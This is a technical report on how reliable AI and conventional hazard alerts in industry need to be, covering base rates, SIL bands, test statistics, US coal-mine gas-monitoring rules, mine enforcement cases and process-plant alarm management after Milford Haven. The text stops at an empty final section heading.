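# Reliability and human oversight standards for AI hazard alerts in industry

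## How the reliability of a hazard alert is measured

Hazard alerts in industry are automated messages that something dangerous may be present, such as flammable gas, fire, a leaking pipe, or a person too close to a moving machine. Fixed sensors with simple set points have produced them for decades. AI systems now do too, usually by running camera images or sensor readings through a model trained on past examples. Some of these systems are advisory, which means the site claims no risk reduction from them in its safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe enough). Others perform a safety function, which means the site relies on them to prevent or limit harm and claims a stated reliability for them. An alert that requires a timely response from a named person is an alarm.

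Regulators, engineers and courts ask how reliable the detection has to be, when a person must review an alert or act on it, and who is responsible for a missed or false one. No single standard covers all three questions. This report starts with reliability because the answers to the other two depend on reliability figures, most of which predate AI and come from gas detectors, nuclear shutdown systems and machine guards.

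### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose a flange on a gas compressor starts to leak. A sensor must first detect the gas. Software then turns the reading into a score, often between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software sends a message to the control room. Someone there reads the message and, if they believe it, closes a valve or orders people out. In some plants, a circuit closes the valve automatically.

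A hazard alert can fail at any step from detection to shutdown. The wind may carry the gas past the sensor. The model may give a real leak a low score because its training data held nothing similar, or the threshold may be too high for a score that was roughly right. The message may be lost in a power failure or buried in a long list of other messages. The person receiving it may be busy, or may have seen forty false alerts that week. The valve may also stick. *Control systems*, guidance on major-hazard plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes actuators (the valves and switches that carry out the shutdown) as frequently the most unreliable part of a shutdown system. An alert that arrives after the gas has ignited also counts as a miss.

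A recall figure on a data sheet therefore covers only part of the chain. If the detector catches 95% of leaks, the person responds correctly 90% of the time (the figure HSE typically assumes) and the valve closes 99% of the time, the whole chain works in about 85% of leaks, provided the failures are independent.

The weak point in gas and fire detection is often coverage, meaning whether there is a detector where the gas goes. In *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations*, HSE asks inspectors to judge the network of detectors as well as each device. According to a technical report on fire and gas systems by the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018), a system whose detectors cover less than 90% of releases cannot cut the risk by a factor of ten, however good its electronics are. For example, with 60% coverage and flawless hardware, 40% of releases go undetected,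 so the risk reduction factor is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Each decision by a monitor has one of four outcomes. If the hazard is present, the monitor either alerts (a true alert) or stays silent (a miss). If the hazard is absent, it either alerts (a false alarm) or correctly stays silent. Recall is the share of real hazards that get an alert, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm chance is the share of hazard-free decisions that produce an alert. The person in the control room sees only alerts and wants to know what share of them are true. This share, which machine-learning texts call precision, is different from both recall and the false-alarm chance.

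These measures can differ by more than people expect. For example, a monitor might make one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, at a site with four real hazards a year, each assumed for simplicity to span one decision. A recall of 95% and a false-alarm chance of 0.1% would sound excellent.

- True alerts: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 a year.
- False alarms: 525,596 × 0.001 ≈ 526 a year.
- Share of alerts that are true: 3.8 ÷ 529.4 ≈ 0.7%.

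So fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. Better recall barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all four hazards, only 0.8% of its alerts would be true. For half the alerts to be true, false alarms would have to fall to 3.8 a year. That requires a false-alarm chance of about 7 in a million, roughly 140 times lower than before.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here because hazards are so rare that a disconnected monitor, which never alerts, is still correct in 99.999% of its decisions.

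A control room might experience the 526 false decisions as far fewer separate episodes. False alarms tend to come in runs, because the steam or low sun that caused one at 10:04 is usually still there at 10:05. If each episode counted as one alert, the share of true alerts would be higher than 0.7%, though how much higher depends on the site and on how the software groups repeated messages.

### Where to put the threshold

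Lowering the threshold catches more hazards and produces more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present given the evidence, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Alerting is a waste only when there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent costs p × M on average. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

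(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F ÷ (F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the monitor should alert even when it is 99.8% likely that nothing is wrong. The monitor in the example gives 526 false alarms a year, which cost 526 units. It also misses one in twenty of the four hazards that occur each year, which costs 200 units on average. The total is 726 units a year, compared with 4,000 with no monitor.

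That conclusion rests on several assumptions, some of them shaky on a real site.

All costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general form of the rule, in which correct decisions may also have costs, and found a published table of loan costs that lacked a common baseline. The same mistake is easy to make with hazards. Evacuating a hall stops production whether or not there was gas, so a table that gives a false evacuation a cost of 1 and a justified one a cost of 0 leaves out the lost production in the second case. If a missed leak costs 1,000, correcting this moves the evacuation threshold only from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000, but if it costs 2, the threshold moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

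The simple rule also assumes that an alert averts the whole harm. If an alert typically arrives in time to avert only half the harm, the gain from alerting is 500 and the threshold roughly doubles, to 1/501. The rule also gives every false alarm the same weight, regardless of how many came before it. If people respond less after many false alarms, each false alarm makes the next true alert less effective, so F = 1 is too low.

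The rule requires a probability, and a model's score is a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 are hazards. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that with a single fixed threshold, scores only need to fall on the correct side of it. The paper is about medical models, but the same mathematics applies here. A monitor that gave every minute of the year the same score of 0.0000076 would be perfectly calibrated at this site but useless.

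Calibration also fails when hazards are rarer on site than in the training data, which is nearly always the case because developers collect hazard examples on purpose. Elkan derived the correction, which is easiest to apply in odds. Suppose half the training examples were hazards and the model gives a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On site, the odds of a hazard in any given minute are about 7.6 in a million. Because the training odds were even, the corrected odds are 9 times 0.0000076, a probability of roughly 0.007%. This is well below the 0.1% threshold, so the monitor should not issue an alert. With a false alert weighted at 1 and a missed hazard at 1,000, the raw score would have to exceed about 0.992 to justify an alert. The correction holds only if hazards and ordinary scenes look the same on site as they did in training and differ only in how often they occur.

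### Failure on demand, failures per hour and the SIL bands

Safety engineers start with the demand, an occasion when the hazard is present and the protection should respond. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the protection fails to respond. If the example monitor were the only protection, its probability of failure on demand would be its miss rate, 5%, and its risk reduction factor would be 20.

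The international standard IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act on demand, the levels allow at most one dangerous failure in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 demands, according to the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs. For protections needed often or all the time, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. Pilz, which makes machine safety equipment, gives the same hourly figures for SIL 1 to 3 on its page about the machinery standard IEC 62061.

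| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The boundary between the two measures is one demand a year, according to HSE. The choice of measure can change whether an alert meets SIL 1. A 5% miss rate falls within the SIL 1 band when measured per demand. But the example site has four demands a year, so the hourly measure applies. If each miss counts as one dangerous failure, 0.2 misses a year over 8,760 hours is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too many even for SIL 1.

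The reliability of a protection that sits idle most of the year depends heavily on inspection. If a valve seizes, nobody notices until someone tests it or a leak exposes the fault. If the valve fails dangerously once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it every year, a fault will have existed for about half a year on average when a test finds it, and the chance that the valve is broken at any given moment is about 1%. Testing every five years would raise that chance to about 5%. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as the system fails, and ten times as often as demands arise.

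Engineers calculate the hourly figures from parts data. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the procedure in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. For an electrical contactor, the engineer starts with the number of switching cycles it survives, the fraction of its failures that are dangerous, and its time in service. The engineer then accounts for the share of dangerous failures that self-checks catch, the layout of redundant channels, and the possibility that one cause disables both channels, to get a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

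None of this covers a working camera whose model fails to recognise a crouching worker. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same failure every time, and chance affects only which inputs occur on site. For ordinary software, the standards prescribe development methods that get stricter at each level, instead of requiring a measured failure rate. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this is not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Good coding practice alone does seem unlikely to ensure that a model recognises a crouching worker, and if Khlaaf is right, a reliability claim for an AI detector has to rely heavily on testing.

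The amount of risk reduction claimed also determines which rules apply. ISA's report leaves fire and gas systems with no claimed risk reduction to local codes. If the claimed risk reduction factor is ten or less, an American standard on safety controls and alarms applies. If it is above ten, the full functional-safety standard applies as well.

### What a clean test run can prove

Suppose testers stage N independent leaks and the monitor catches every one. If its true miss rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^N. Once that chance falls below 5%, the testers can rule out a miss rate of q or higher with 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 1% therefore takes 299 leaks without a miss, and supporting one below 0.1% takes 2,995. The number needed is approximately three divided by the miss rate.

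Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, for which the formula requires 4,603 demands (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*).

A data sheet may quote either a best estimate of the probability of failure or a confidence limit on it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a common Bayesian estimate, (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which assumes no prior knowledge of that probability. After 299 demands without a failure, the estimate is 1/301, or about 0.33%. The same test also supports the claim that the probability is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

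If a monitor built on conventional software misses a hazard during the test, engineers correct the fault and restart the count. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that a trained network has no faulty line to repair and will always retain some errors. Testers can plan beforehand to allow one miss, in which case the same 1% claim needs 473 demands. A test that allows no misses often fails good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 demands without a miss only 22% of the time. By a standard formula that Wiesbrock gives, a test needs about 2,000 demands to pass this detector four times in five and wrongly pass a 1% detector only one time in twenty.

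At four real hazards a year, 299 demands would take about 75 years to accumulate and 2,995 would take about 750, so nobody can establish a low miss rate by waiting for real hazards. False-alarm rates can be measured sooner because every minute without a hazard is a trial. About 290 days without a false alarm would support a false-alarm chance below 7 in a million per minute, if the minutes were independent.

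The figure of 299 depends heavily on the demands being independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), on self-driving cars, allows a demand to be a trip, a mission or a scenario, so long as the tester can justify treating the demands as independent draws from the same mix. For a hazard monitor the natural unit is the leak, so one leak filmed for 299 minutes counts as one demand. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates the requirement for a whole operation from the requirement for a single image. In its aviation example, the limit is 2 undetected signs in 10,000 taxi operations, and the requirement for each image is derived from that limit. Such a conversion can go wrong if it assumes that errors are independent. If a monitor makes three decisions during a three-minute leak and each misses it 37% of the time,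 all three would miss only about 5% of leaks if their errors were independent. But if the cause is a pillar in front of the camera, all three fail together, as they do with any error shared between video frames.

### Why test demands seldom match the site

IEC 61508 sets conditions for this kind of statistical test. The first, that the test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation, is the hardest to meet. Testers cannot set a compressor hall on fire, so they stage small, simplified versions of the hazard or use footage from other sites. Even with perfect footage, they would need to know how often each kind of hazard occurs, and nobody has good figures for events that happen four times a year. The site also changes with the seasons and with every new piece of equipment.

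Wiesbrock shows how the mix of test data affects measured accuracy, using a toy classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%, although both have worked correctly. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by reweighting the results. A good average can also hide poor performance on one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a person detector meets its overall limit on misses while missing people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate.

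Reweighting cannot make up for having almost no tests of one class of hazard. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes a case with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five kinds of demand. If the site has the same mix, the tests support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. But only six tests were of the rarest kind, which was expected to make up 0.2% of demands. Suppose it actually makes up about 10% on site. Six failure-free tests cannot exclude a 39% failure rate for that kind, so the bound for the whole system rises to 4%, forty times higher, even though no failure has occurred. Adding only 300 tests of the rare kind beforehand would have kept the bound to about 2 in 1,000.

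Offshore gas detection illustrates how much detection rates can differ between simulations and practice. Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, compared simulated leaks with the British record. In the simulations, with detectors spaced for a five-metre gas cloud, the system detected 62 of 64 leaks (97%). Fixed detectors caught only 51.5% of the 2,619 real releases on British offshore installations between 1992 and 2015. The comparison is not quite fair because the simulated leaks were mostly large, but even among major real releases the detection rate was only 64%. The industry usually attributes the low overall rate to the many tiny leaks, but excluding minor releases raises it only to 55.5%.

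A more likely explanation is that the platforms did not have the detector layout the experiments assumed, though the evidence for this is thin. Hilditch and McNay examined 27 real detector layouts. Fewer than half used the five-metre approach, and fewer than half of those reached typical coverage targets. They could not match layouts to individual leaks because operators did not have to submit a layout when they reported a leak.

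## Gas monitors in American coal mines: thresholds and duties fixed by law

American coal-mine law fixes the gas level at which a monitor must respond, what must happen next and who must do it. It sets no maximum miss rate or SIL band for the monitor. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) enforces the rules, which are in Part 75 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The monitoring rules deal mainly with methane and carbon monoxide. Methane escapes from coal as machines cut it and can explode once it makes up about 5% of the air. Carbon monoxide is an early sign of fire.

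### Methane: 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0%

Under § 75.342, every machine that cuts or loads coal at the face must carry an MSHA-approved methane monitor, with its sensor as close to the face as practicable. At 1.0% methane the monitor gives a warning signal, which must be visible to someone who can switch the machine off. At 2.0% the monitor automatically cuts the power, or stops the engine if the machine runs on diesel.

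A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 75.323 Actions for excessive methane*, covers what people must do. If methane reaches 1.0% in a working place or in the fresh air flowing towards it, they must switch off the electrical equipment in the affected area, change the ventilation at once and stop all other work until the level falls below 1.0%. At 1.5%, they must also disconnect the power at its source, and everyone must leave the area except those whom mine law allows to stay, such as people needed to fix the problem.

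If people follow the rules, the machine is off and the miners have left before the automatic cut-off would operate. The cut-off is for cases where gas rises faster than anyone responds or the crew ignores the warning. It does less than people are supposed to do, because it stops only the machine that carries the monitor.

Besides the monitor, the rules require a qualified person to test for methane at the start of each shift, before anyone switches on equipment in a working place, and every 20 minutes while the equipment runs. These tests can reveal a monitor that reads low, but methane could still build up between them.

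A mine that monitors methane continuously can also qualify for a more lenient threshold. Normally, the operator must change the ventilation immediately when methane reaches 1.0% in the air leaving a working section. The operator may wait until 1.5% if the mine moves at least 27,000 cubic feet of air a minute through the section, monitors the methane continuously and keeps spreading rock dust, which helps prevent explosions. In either case, the operator must withdraw people at 1.5%.

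### Carbon monoxide: withdrawal before anyone knows the cause

The carbon monoxide rules apply to atmospheric monitoring systems, networks of fixed sensors that report to the surface. A mine must have one if it ventilates its working sections with air that has passed along a conveyor belt, because that air would carry smoke from a belt fire straight to the miners. eCFR's *§ 75.351 Atmospheric monitoring systems* sets the alert level at 5 parts per million (ppm) above the mine's ambient level and the alarm level at 10 ppm above it. The mine's MSHA-approved ventilation plan specifies the ambient level. If that level is 3 ppm, the system alerts at 8 ppm and alarms at 13 ppm.

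Whenever anyone is underground, a designated system operator must be on duty on the surface, with monitoring as a primary duty. In an emergency, responding to it becomes that person's only duty. When a signal arrives, § 75.352 requires the following steps:

1. The system operator identifies the sensor and promptly notifies the "appropriate personnel", whose names and contact details must be at the operator's post.
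2. Those people promptly begin to investigate the cause.
3. If one sensor has reached the alarm level, or two consecutive sensors are at the alert level at the same time, they also warn the miners in the affected areas and withdraw them to a safe location.

Miners must be withdrawn without waiting for the investigation. The only exception is when the cause "is known not to be a hazard to miners". A guess that the sensor has picked up diesel exhaust again does not seem to meet that standard, even if exhaust caused the last ten signals. In terms of the cost rule in the previous section, the threshold for evacuating is close to zero.

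When a sensor reaches the alarm level, or two consecutive sensors alert together, the system must automatically sound an alarm in the affected working sections and on the surface, so the system operator cannot hold it back.

| Signal | Required response | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Methane at 1.0% in a working place | People switch off equipment, change the ventilation and stop other work | How to change the ventilation |
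| Methane at 1.5% in a working place | People leave and disconnect the power at its source | How far the affected area extends |
| Methane at 2.0% at a machine's monitor, or a fault in the monitor | The monitor stops the machine | Nothing |
| Carbon monoxide 5 ppm above ambient at one sensor | The system operator notifies others, who investigate | What caused the signal and whether to withdraw anyone |
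| Carbon monoxide 10 ppm above ambient, or two consecutive sensors at 5 ppm above | Miners receive a warning and leave | Whether the cause is already known to be harmless |

To reduce false alarms, a mine's ventilation plan may allow a delay of up to three minutes before a signal sounds. The mine must demonstrate a need for the delay and may use it only to account for carbon monoxide that does not come from a fire. During a three-minute delay, smoke travels 300 feet in a belt entry where the air moves at 100 feet a minute.

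The regulation also covers sensor placement, which was the weak point offshore. Sensors along a belt may be at most 1,000 feet apart, or 500 feet where the air moves at 50 to 100 feet a minute and 350 feet where it moves more slowly. Where the air moves at 100 feet a minute or faster, carbon monoxide therefore drifts from one sensor to the next within ten minutes. The system operator must have a map of the sensors and the airflow, and the mine must update it within 24 hours of any change.

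### Why a monitor fault counts as a hazard

A methane monitor must stop its machine when methane reaches 2.0% or when the monitor is not operating properly. In the carbon monoxide system, a broken circuit or electrical malfunction must trigger a signal on the surface, and the system operator and investigators must respond to it as they would to an alert. The rules require this because a dead sensor and clean air look the same from the control room, so miners who kept working through a fault could not know whether the air was clean.

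A belt may keep running while its sensors are not working if people monitor in their place. If one sensor fails, a trained person must stand at its location with a detector at least as sensitive. If two or more adjacent sensors fail, the mine can station someone at each or send a patrol through the whole affected area every hour. If the entire system fails, patrols must cover its whole area every hour. The people monitoring report readings to the system operator at least once an hour, and immediately if a reading reaches the alert level, unless they know the source is harmless.

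These provisions work only for faults that someone notices. A sensor that has drifted and now reads 0.6% when the air holds 1.2% gives no fault signal, so the rules also require technicians to calibrate methane monitors and carbon monoxide sensors with gas of known concentration at least every 31 days. For carbon monoxide, the test gas must be strong enough to set off the alarm and within 2% of its stated concentration. If a sensor drifted out of range once in ten years on average, it would be out of range about 0.4% of the time with monthly tests, compared with about 5% with yearly tests.

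CDC's *Methane Detection and Monitoring*, a page from the American public health agency's mining programme, describes the monitors' response time as an unknown. Response time is how long a sensor takes to settle on its final reading after gas reaches it. Methane can rise and fall quickly while a machine is cutting, so even a correctly calibrated sensor can settle on the right value too late.

Belt sensors and alarms must also be checked visually on every production shift in which the belts run, and the alarms must be tested every seven days to confirm that they work. Before a calibration that will set off alarms, the system operator must tell the affected miners, so that they do not take the alarms as a sign of fire or, perhaps worse, assume that a later fire alarm is only another calibration.

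The system operator must have annual training that includes the mine's ventilation, its evacuation programme and the correct response to each kind of signal. The operator must also travel to all working sections at least every six months. Where belt air ventilates the working sections, every miner must learn each year what to do when a signal sounds.

After every alert or alarm, someone must record the date, the time, the sensor and the cause by the end of the shift. The mine keeps these records for at least a year, and miners and inspectors may read them. A reader could use them to work out how often each sensor gives a false alarm, although § 75.351 does not require this. The records don't show how often a sensor misses a fire, because a fire that no sensor detects leaves no entry.

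### Two mines that defeated their monitors

Gary May was superintendent of the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. He admitted telling miners to rewire the methane detector on a piece of equipment so that the equipment could run illegally. A court sentenced him to 21 months in prison and a $20,000 fine for conspiracy to impede MSHA, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia, in *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*. May also admitted giving advance warning of inspections, hiding violations and ordering the falsification of an examination book, so his sentence does not show what courts impose for bypassing a monitor alone. The prosecutors' announcement does not link the rewiring to the explosion.

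An earlier case is more useful for understanding the law because nobody had touched the monitor. In August 1994 an inspector at a Jim Walter Resources mine in Alabama found plastic curtains spread along the floor of a longwall, a long coal face that a machine cuts from end to end. The curtains also hung past the monitor at the far end of the longwall. Methane was seeping from the floor, and the curtains carried it behind the monitor. The inspector measured 2.2% methane behind the curtains, enough to trigger a power cutoff, but 1.2% at the sensor.

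In 1997, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission rejected the company's arguments that nothing was physically wrong with the monitor and that the company could not have failed to act on gas it did not know about. The decision, reproduced in Ezel's *Jim Walter Resources, Inc. (FMSHRC SE 95-140)*, answered the first argument by holding that a monitor is not in "proper operating condition" if the mine's operator has knowingly prevented gas from reaching it.

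The second argument was stronger, because MSHA itself had said in 1996 that an operator breaches § 75.323 only by failing to act once aware of methane, not merely because the gas is present. But the Commission held that an operator that keeps itself from finding out can count as aware. It also upheld a finding of "unwarrantable failure", which exposes a mine to heavier sanctions.

The company would therefore not breach § 75.323 merely because a well-maintained monitor missed a gas release. Its responsibility is to keep the monitor able to detect gas and to act on what the monitor detects.

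### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

The methane monitor rule last changed in 1996, and the two sections on atmospheric monitoring systems in 2008. A pending proposal, MSHA's *Ventilation Plan Approval Criteria* (2025), could affect how MSHA applies them. It would end the power of MSHA's district managers to require a mine's ventilation plan to include provisions that the regulations do not list. MSHA argues that the statute does not support this power and that it lets officials make binding rules without public comment. MSHA assumes that managers currently require changes to half of the 774 plans and revisions that mines submit each year.

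The proposal would not change the gas thresholds. The ambient carbon monoxide level and any lower alert settings would stay in the plan because the regulations list them. But a manager could no longer require monitoring measures that the regulations do not mention. MSHA held a hearing on September 16, 2026, and took comments until the end of that month, according to its *Roof Control and Ventilation Public Hearings* (2026). At the start of December, MSHA still listed the rule as a proposal.

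MSHA finished several other mine rules in 2026, but none were about gas monitoring. Four rules, on conveyor belts, flame safety lamps, diesel emissions and blacksmith shops, took effect on July 27, according to AIHA's *MSHA Removes Requirements It Says Are Outdated, Not Applicable* (2026). EHS Today's *5 Final Rules Issued for Mine Safety* (2026) covers five more from November, including rules on lamps and foam generators.

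### Applying the rules to a learned detector

A gas sensor is easy to check because it measures one physical quantity. If it trips at 2.1% methane, it should also trip at 3%, so two gas mixtures can test most of its important behavior. MSHA's *Methane Monitor Dust Resistance Test* (2016) uses mixtures of 1.5% and 2.1%, one on each side of the cut-off level, in a dust-filled chamber. The tester knows the methane concentration, so any error must come from the monitor.

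A camera that detects people near machines cannot be checked against a standard sample in the way a gas monitor can be checked with a bottle of gas. A model that recognises a standing worker in a bright vest may still miss one crouching in dust, and these cases do not differ along a single scale as gas concentrations do. A monthly check with a fixed set of staged scenes could catch a dirty lens or a bad software update, but it would show only that the detector had not got worse. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of people would still require something like the 299 independent demands calculated earlier.

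A regulation requiring action at a model score of 0.9 would also make little sense, because the meaning of that score depends on the model and its training data. The regulation could instead define the hazard, such as a person within three metres of a moving machine, and let the developer choose the score threshold. Inspectors could check the distance with a tape measure, but the regulation would then need a separate limit on how often the system misses the hazard.

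The treatment of faults carries over only in part to AI cameras. Software can stop a machine when the camera feed freezes or goes dark, but there is no fault to report when a working camera films a person the model does not recognise. The Jim Walter ruling may transfer better, since knowingly parking a trailer in front of a safety camera would be much like hanging a curtain past a methane monitor.

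Compulsory withdrawal would be hard to apply to a detector with many false alarms. The example monitor in the previous section gave 526 false alarms a year, so miners would have to leave the area more than once a day on average.

A model might be more useful for telling whether carbon monoxide comes from diesel exhaust or a fire. Section 75.351 requires MSHA's approval, through the ventilation plan, for methods that reduce the need for time delays, and such a model would probably count as one. Even with approval, a 98% score for "exhaust" would be weak grounds for keeping miners underground, because § 75.352 requires the cause to be known.

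## Process-plant alarms and the credit given to a human response

Mine law fixes what people must do when a monitor sounds, but at refineries and chemical plants the site operator (the company running the plant) mostly chooses its own alarms and the response to each. It may also count a person's response as part of its protection against a major accident.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarm rates

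On the morning of July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several process units. During the recovery, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. Roughly five hours after the storm, the drum that keeps liquid out of the flare overfilled, and a corroded pipe leading from it broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

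In the last 11 minutes, the two control-room operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. If they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had under five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act on it. The site had also classed most of its alarms as high priority, so the priorities did little to help them choose which to handle first.

The alarms were one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed, control panel graphics with no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it needed to be shut down.

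HSE published a review of alarm practice in the chemical and power industries in 1998. A year later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), whose members own and run industrial plants, issued EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. The international standard IEC 62682, published in 2014, draws heavily on ISA-18.2.

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that a pump has started is therefore not an alarm, and neither is a camera's alert if nobody has decided how the recipient should respond. Under HSE's principles of alarm management, every alarm likewise needs a defined response and must sound early enough for the person to carry it out before the situation escalates. Events that don't need the operator's attention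 can go into a log.

The standards also limit how many alarms one person should receive.

| Alarms reaching one operator | How the standards treat it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 minutes, as a long-term average | Very likely acceptable |
| 2 in 10 minutes, as a long-term average | The most a person can manage (ISA-18.2) |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood (ISA-18.2) |
| More than 100 in the 10 minutes after an upset | Definitely excessive (EEMUA 191) |
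| About 125 in 10 minutes | Milford Haven, if the two operators shared the alarms equally |

An alarm flood ends when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 recommends that an operator spend less than 1% of the time in a flood. That still allows almost 88 hours a year, and those hours are likely to come when something has gone wrong.

To meet these limits, a site reviews each of its alarms, a process called rationalisation. A team records the alarm's likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and the priority. If the team can't name a response, the site should remove the alarm. ISA-18.2 suggests giving the highest priority to only about 5% of alarms. HSE's guidance on control systems describes other ways to prevent alarm floods, such as grouping related alarms and suppressing a "high" alarm once the "high-high"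 alarm for the same reading has sounded. Operators can also shelve a repeating alarm, which silences it temporarily, but the site then needs a control that brings it back.

The example monitor in the first section gave 526 false alarms a year, or 1.4 a day, well below the limit of 144 a day (one every ten minutes). But a hundred cameras with the same false-alarm rate would produce 144 false alarms a day, which would use up the operator's whole allowance without any alarms from other instruments. The limits also apply to the total number of alarms, true or false, so the single monitor would meet them easily even though more than 99% of its alarms are false.

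### One failure in ten, or one in a hundred

When a safety function depends on someone taking action, HSE treats that person as part of the safety system. In a well-designed system, the usual assumption is that the person fails to act correctly on one demand in ten. A site may be able to claim one failure in a hundred, but no better, if it has taken exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and monitors and reviews those arrangements.

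These are round numbers for design work, and a site cannot assume that its own staff achieve them. HSE's more recent advice to inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, deliberately does not specify what reliability to assign to a person. HSE warns that the formal methods for estimating human error need experts to apply them and are prone to user error.

One such method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The assessor picks a basic error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. The basic rate for following a procedure with some checking is 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and the assessor judges how much of that effect applies. If the assessor judges that 20% applies, the error rate is 0.003 × (1 + 10 × 0.2), or 0.9%, which just supports the one-in-a-hundred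 claim. A judgment of 90% gives an error rate of 3%, three times the claimed rate.

HSE treats an alarm more strictly when more risk reduction is claimed for it, and the boundary is a factor of ten, as in ISA's report on fire and gas systems. An alarm credited with reducing the risk by a factor of up to ten is a "low integrity safety instrumented alarm function". Above ten, the alarm and the person together count as a safety instrumented system (equipment dedicated to bringing a plant to a safe state) and must meet IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. Both kinds of alarm need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one. The claim covers the sensor, the signal, the person's response and whatever the person operates, such as a valve.

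A typical person therefore uses up the whole failure allowance for a risk reduction factor of ten, because the chain would fail on one demand in ten even if every other part worked perfectly. A person at the best permitted figure likewise limits the chain to a factor of 100, the bottom of SIL 2. HSE refers to SIL 2 alarm systems, but that level makes sense only for the equipment, because the complete chain cannot be more reliable than the person in it.

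### Conditions for the credit

HSE takes its conditions for safety-related alarms from EEMUA 191. The alarm must be independent of the process control system and of other alarms, unless those are also designed as safety systems. Otherwise one fault can both cause the hazard and disable the alarm. If a level sensor sticks at 60% while a tank is filling, the control system keeps filling the tank, and an alarm set at 90% on the same sensor never sounds. The Buncefield fuel depot lost its tank alarms in much this way in 2005.

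Each alarm must have a clear written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the person responding must have trained in it. "Press the red button, then leave the hall" would qualify, but "Investigate and take appropriate action" hardly would. Many AI alerts would have difficulty meeting this condition. If a model reports an "anomaly" on a compressor without identifying the fault, it is hard for the site to write a fixed response, because the right action for a leaking seal may be wrong for a failing bearing.

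The alarm must look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay on display while it is active. The site must also state the workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verify both.

The whole response has to fit within the time available. For example, gas from a leak might reach an ignition source in ten minutes. The sensor might take one minute to respond, the operator three to notice the alarm and decide what to do, a colleague five to walk to a manual valve, and the valve two to close. That response would take eleven minutes, so it would earn no credit. A motorised valve that the operator can close from the control room would remove the five-minute walk. A lower alarm threshold could also gain time, but it would cause more false alarms.

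Equipment is tested routinely, but an operator's response is harder to test. By the formula used earlier for test demands, 29 consecutive drills without an error would support a failure rate below one in ten with 95% confidence. At one drill a week, that takes about seven months. Supporting a rate below one in a hundred would take 299 drills, or almost six years. The drills would also have to resemble real demands by coming unannounced, at night and in the middle of other alarms, because an operator who expects a drill will do better than one who faces an alarm after three quiet months.

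### The arithmetic of a detector and a person

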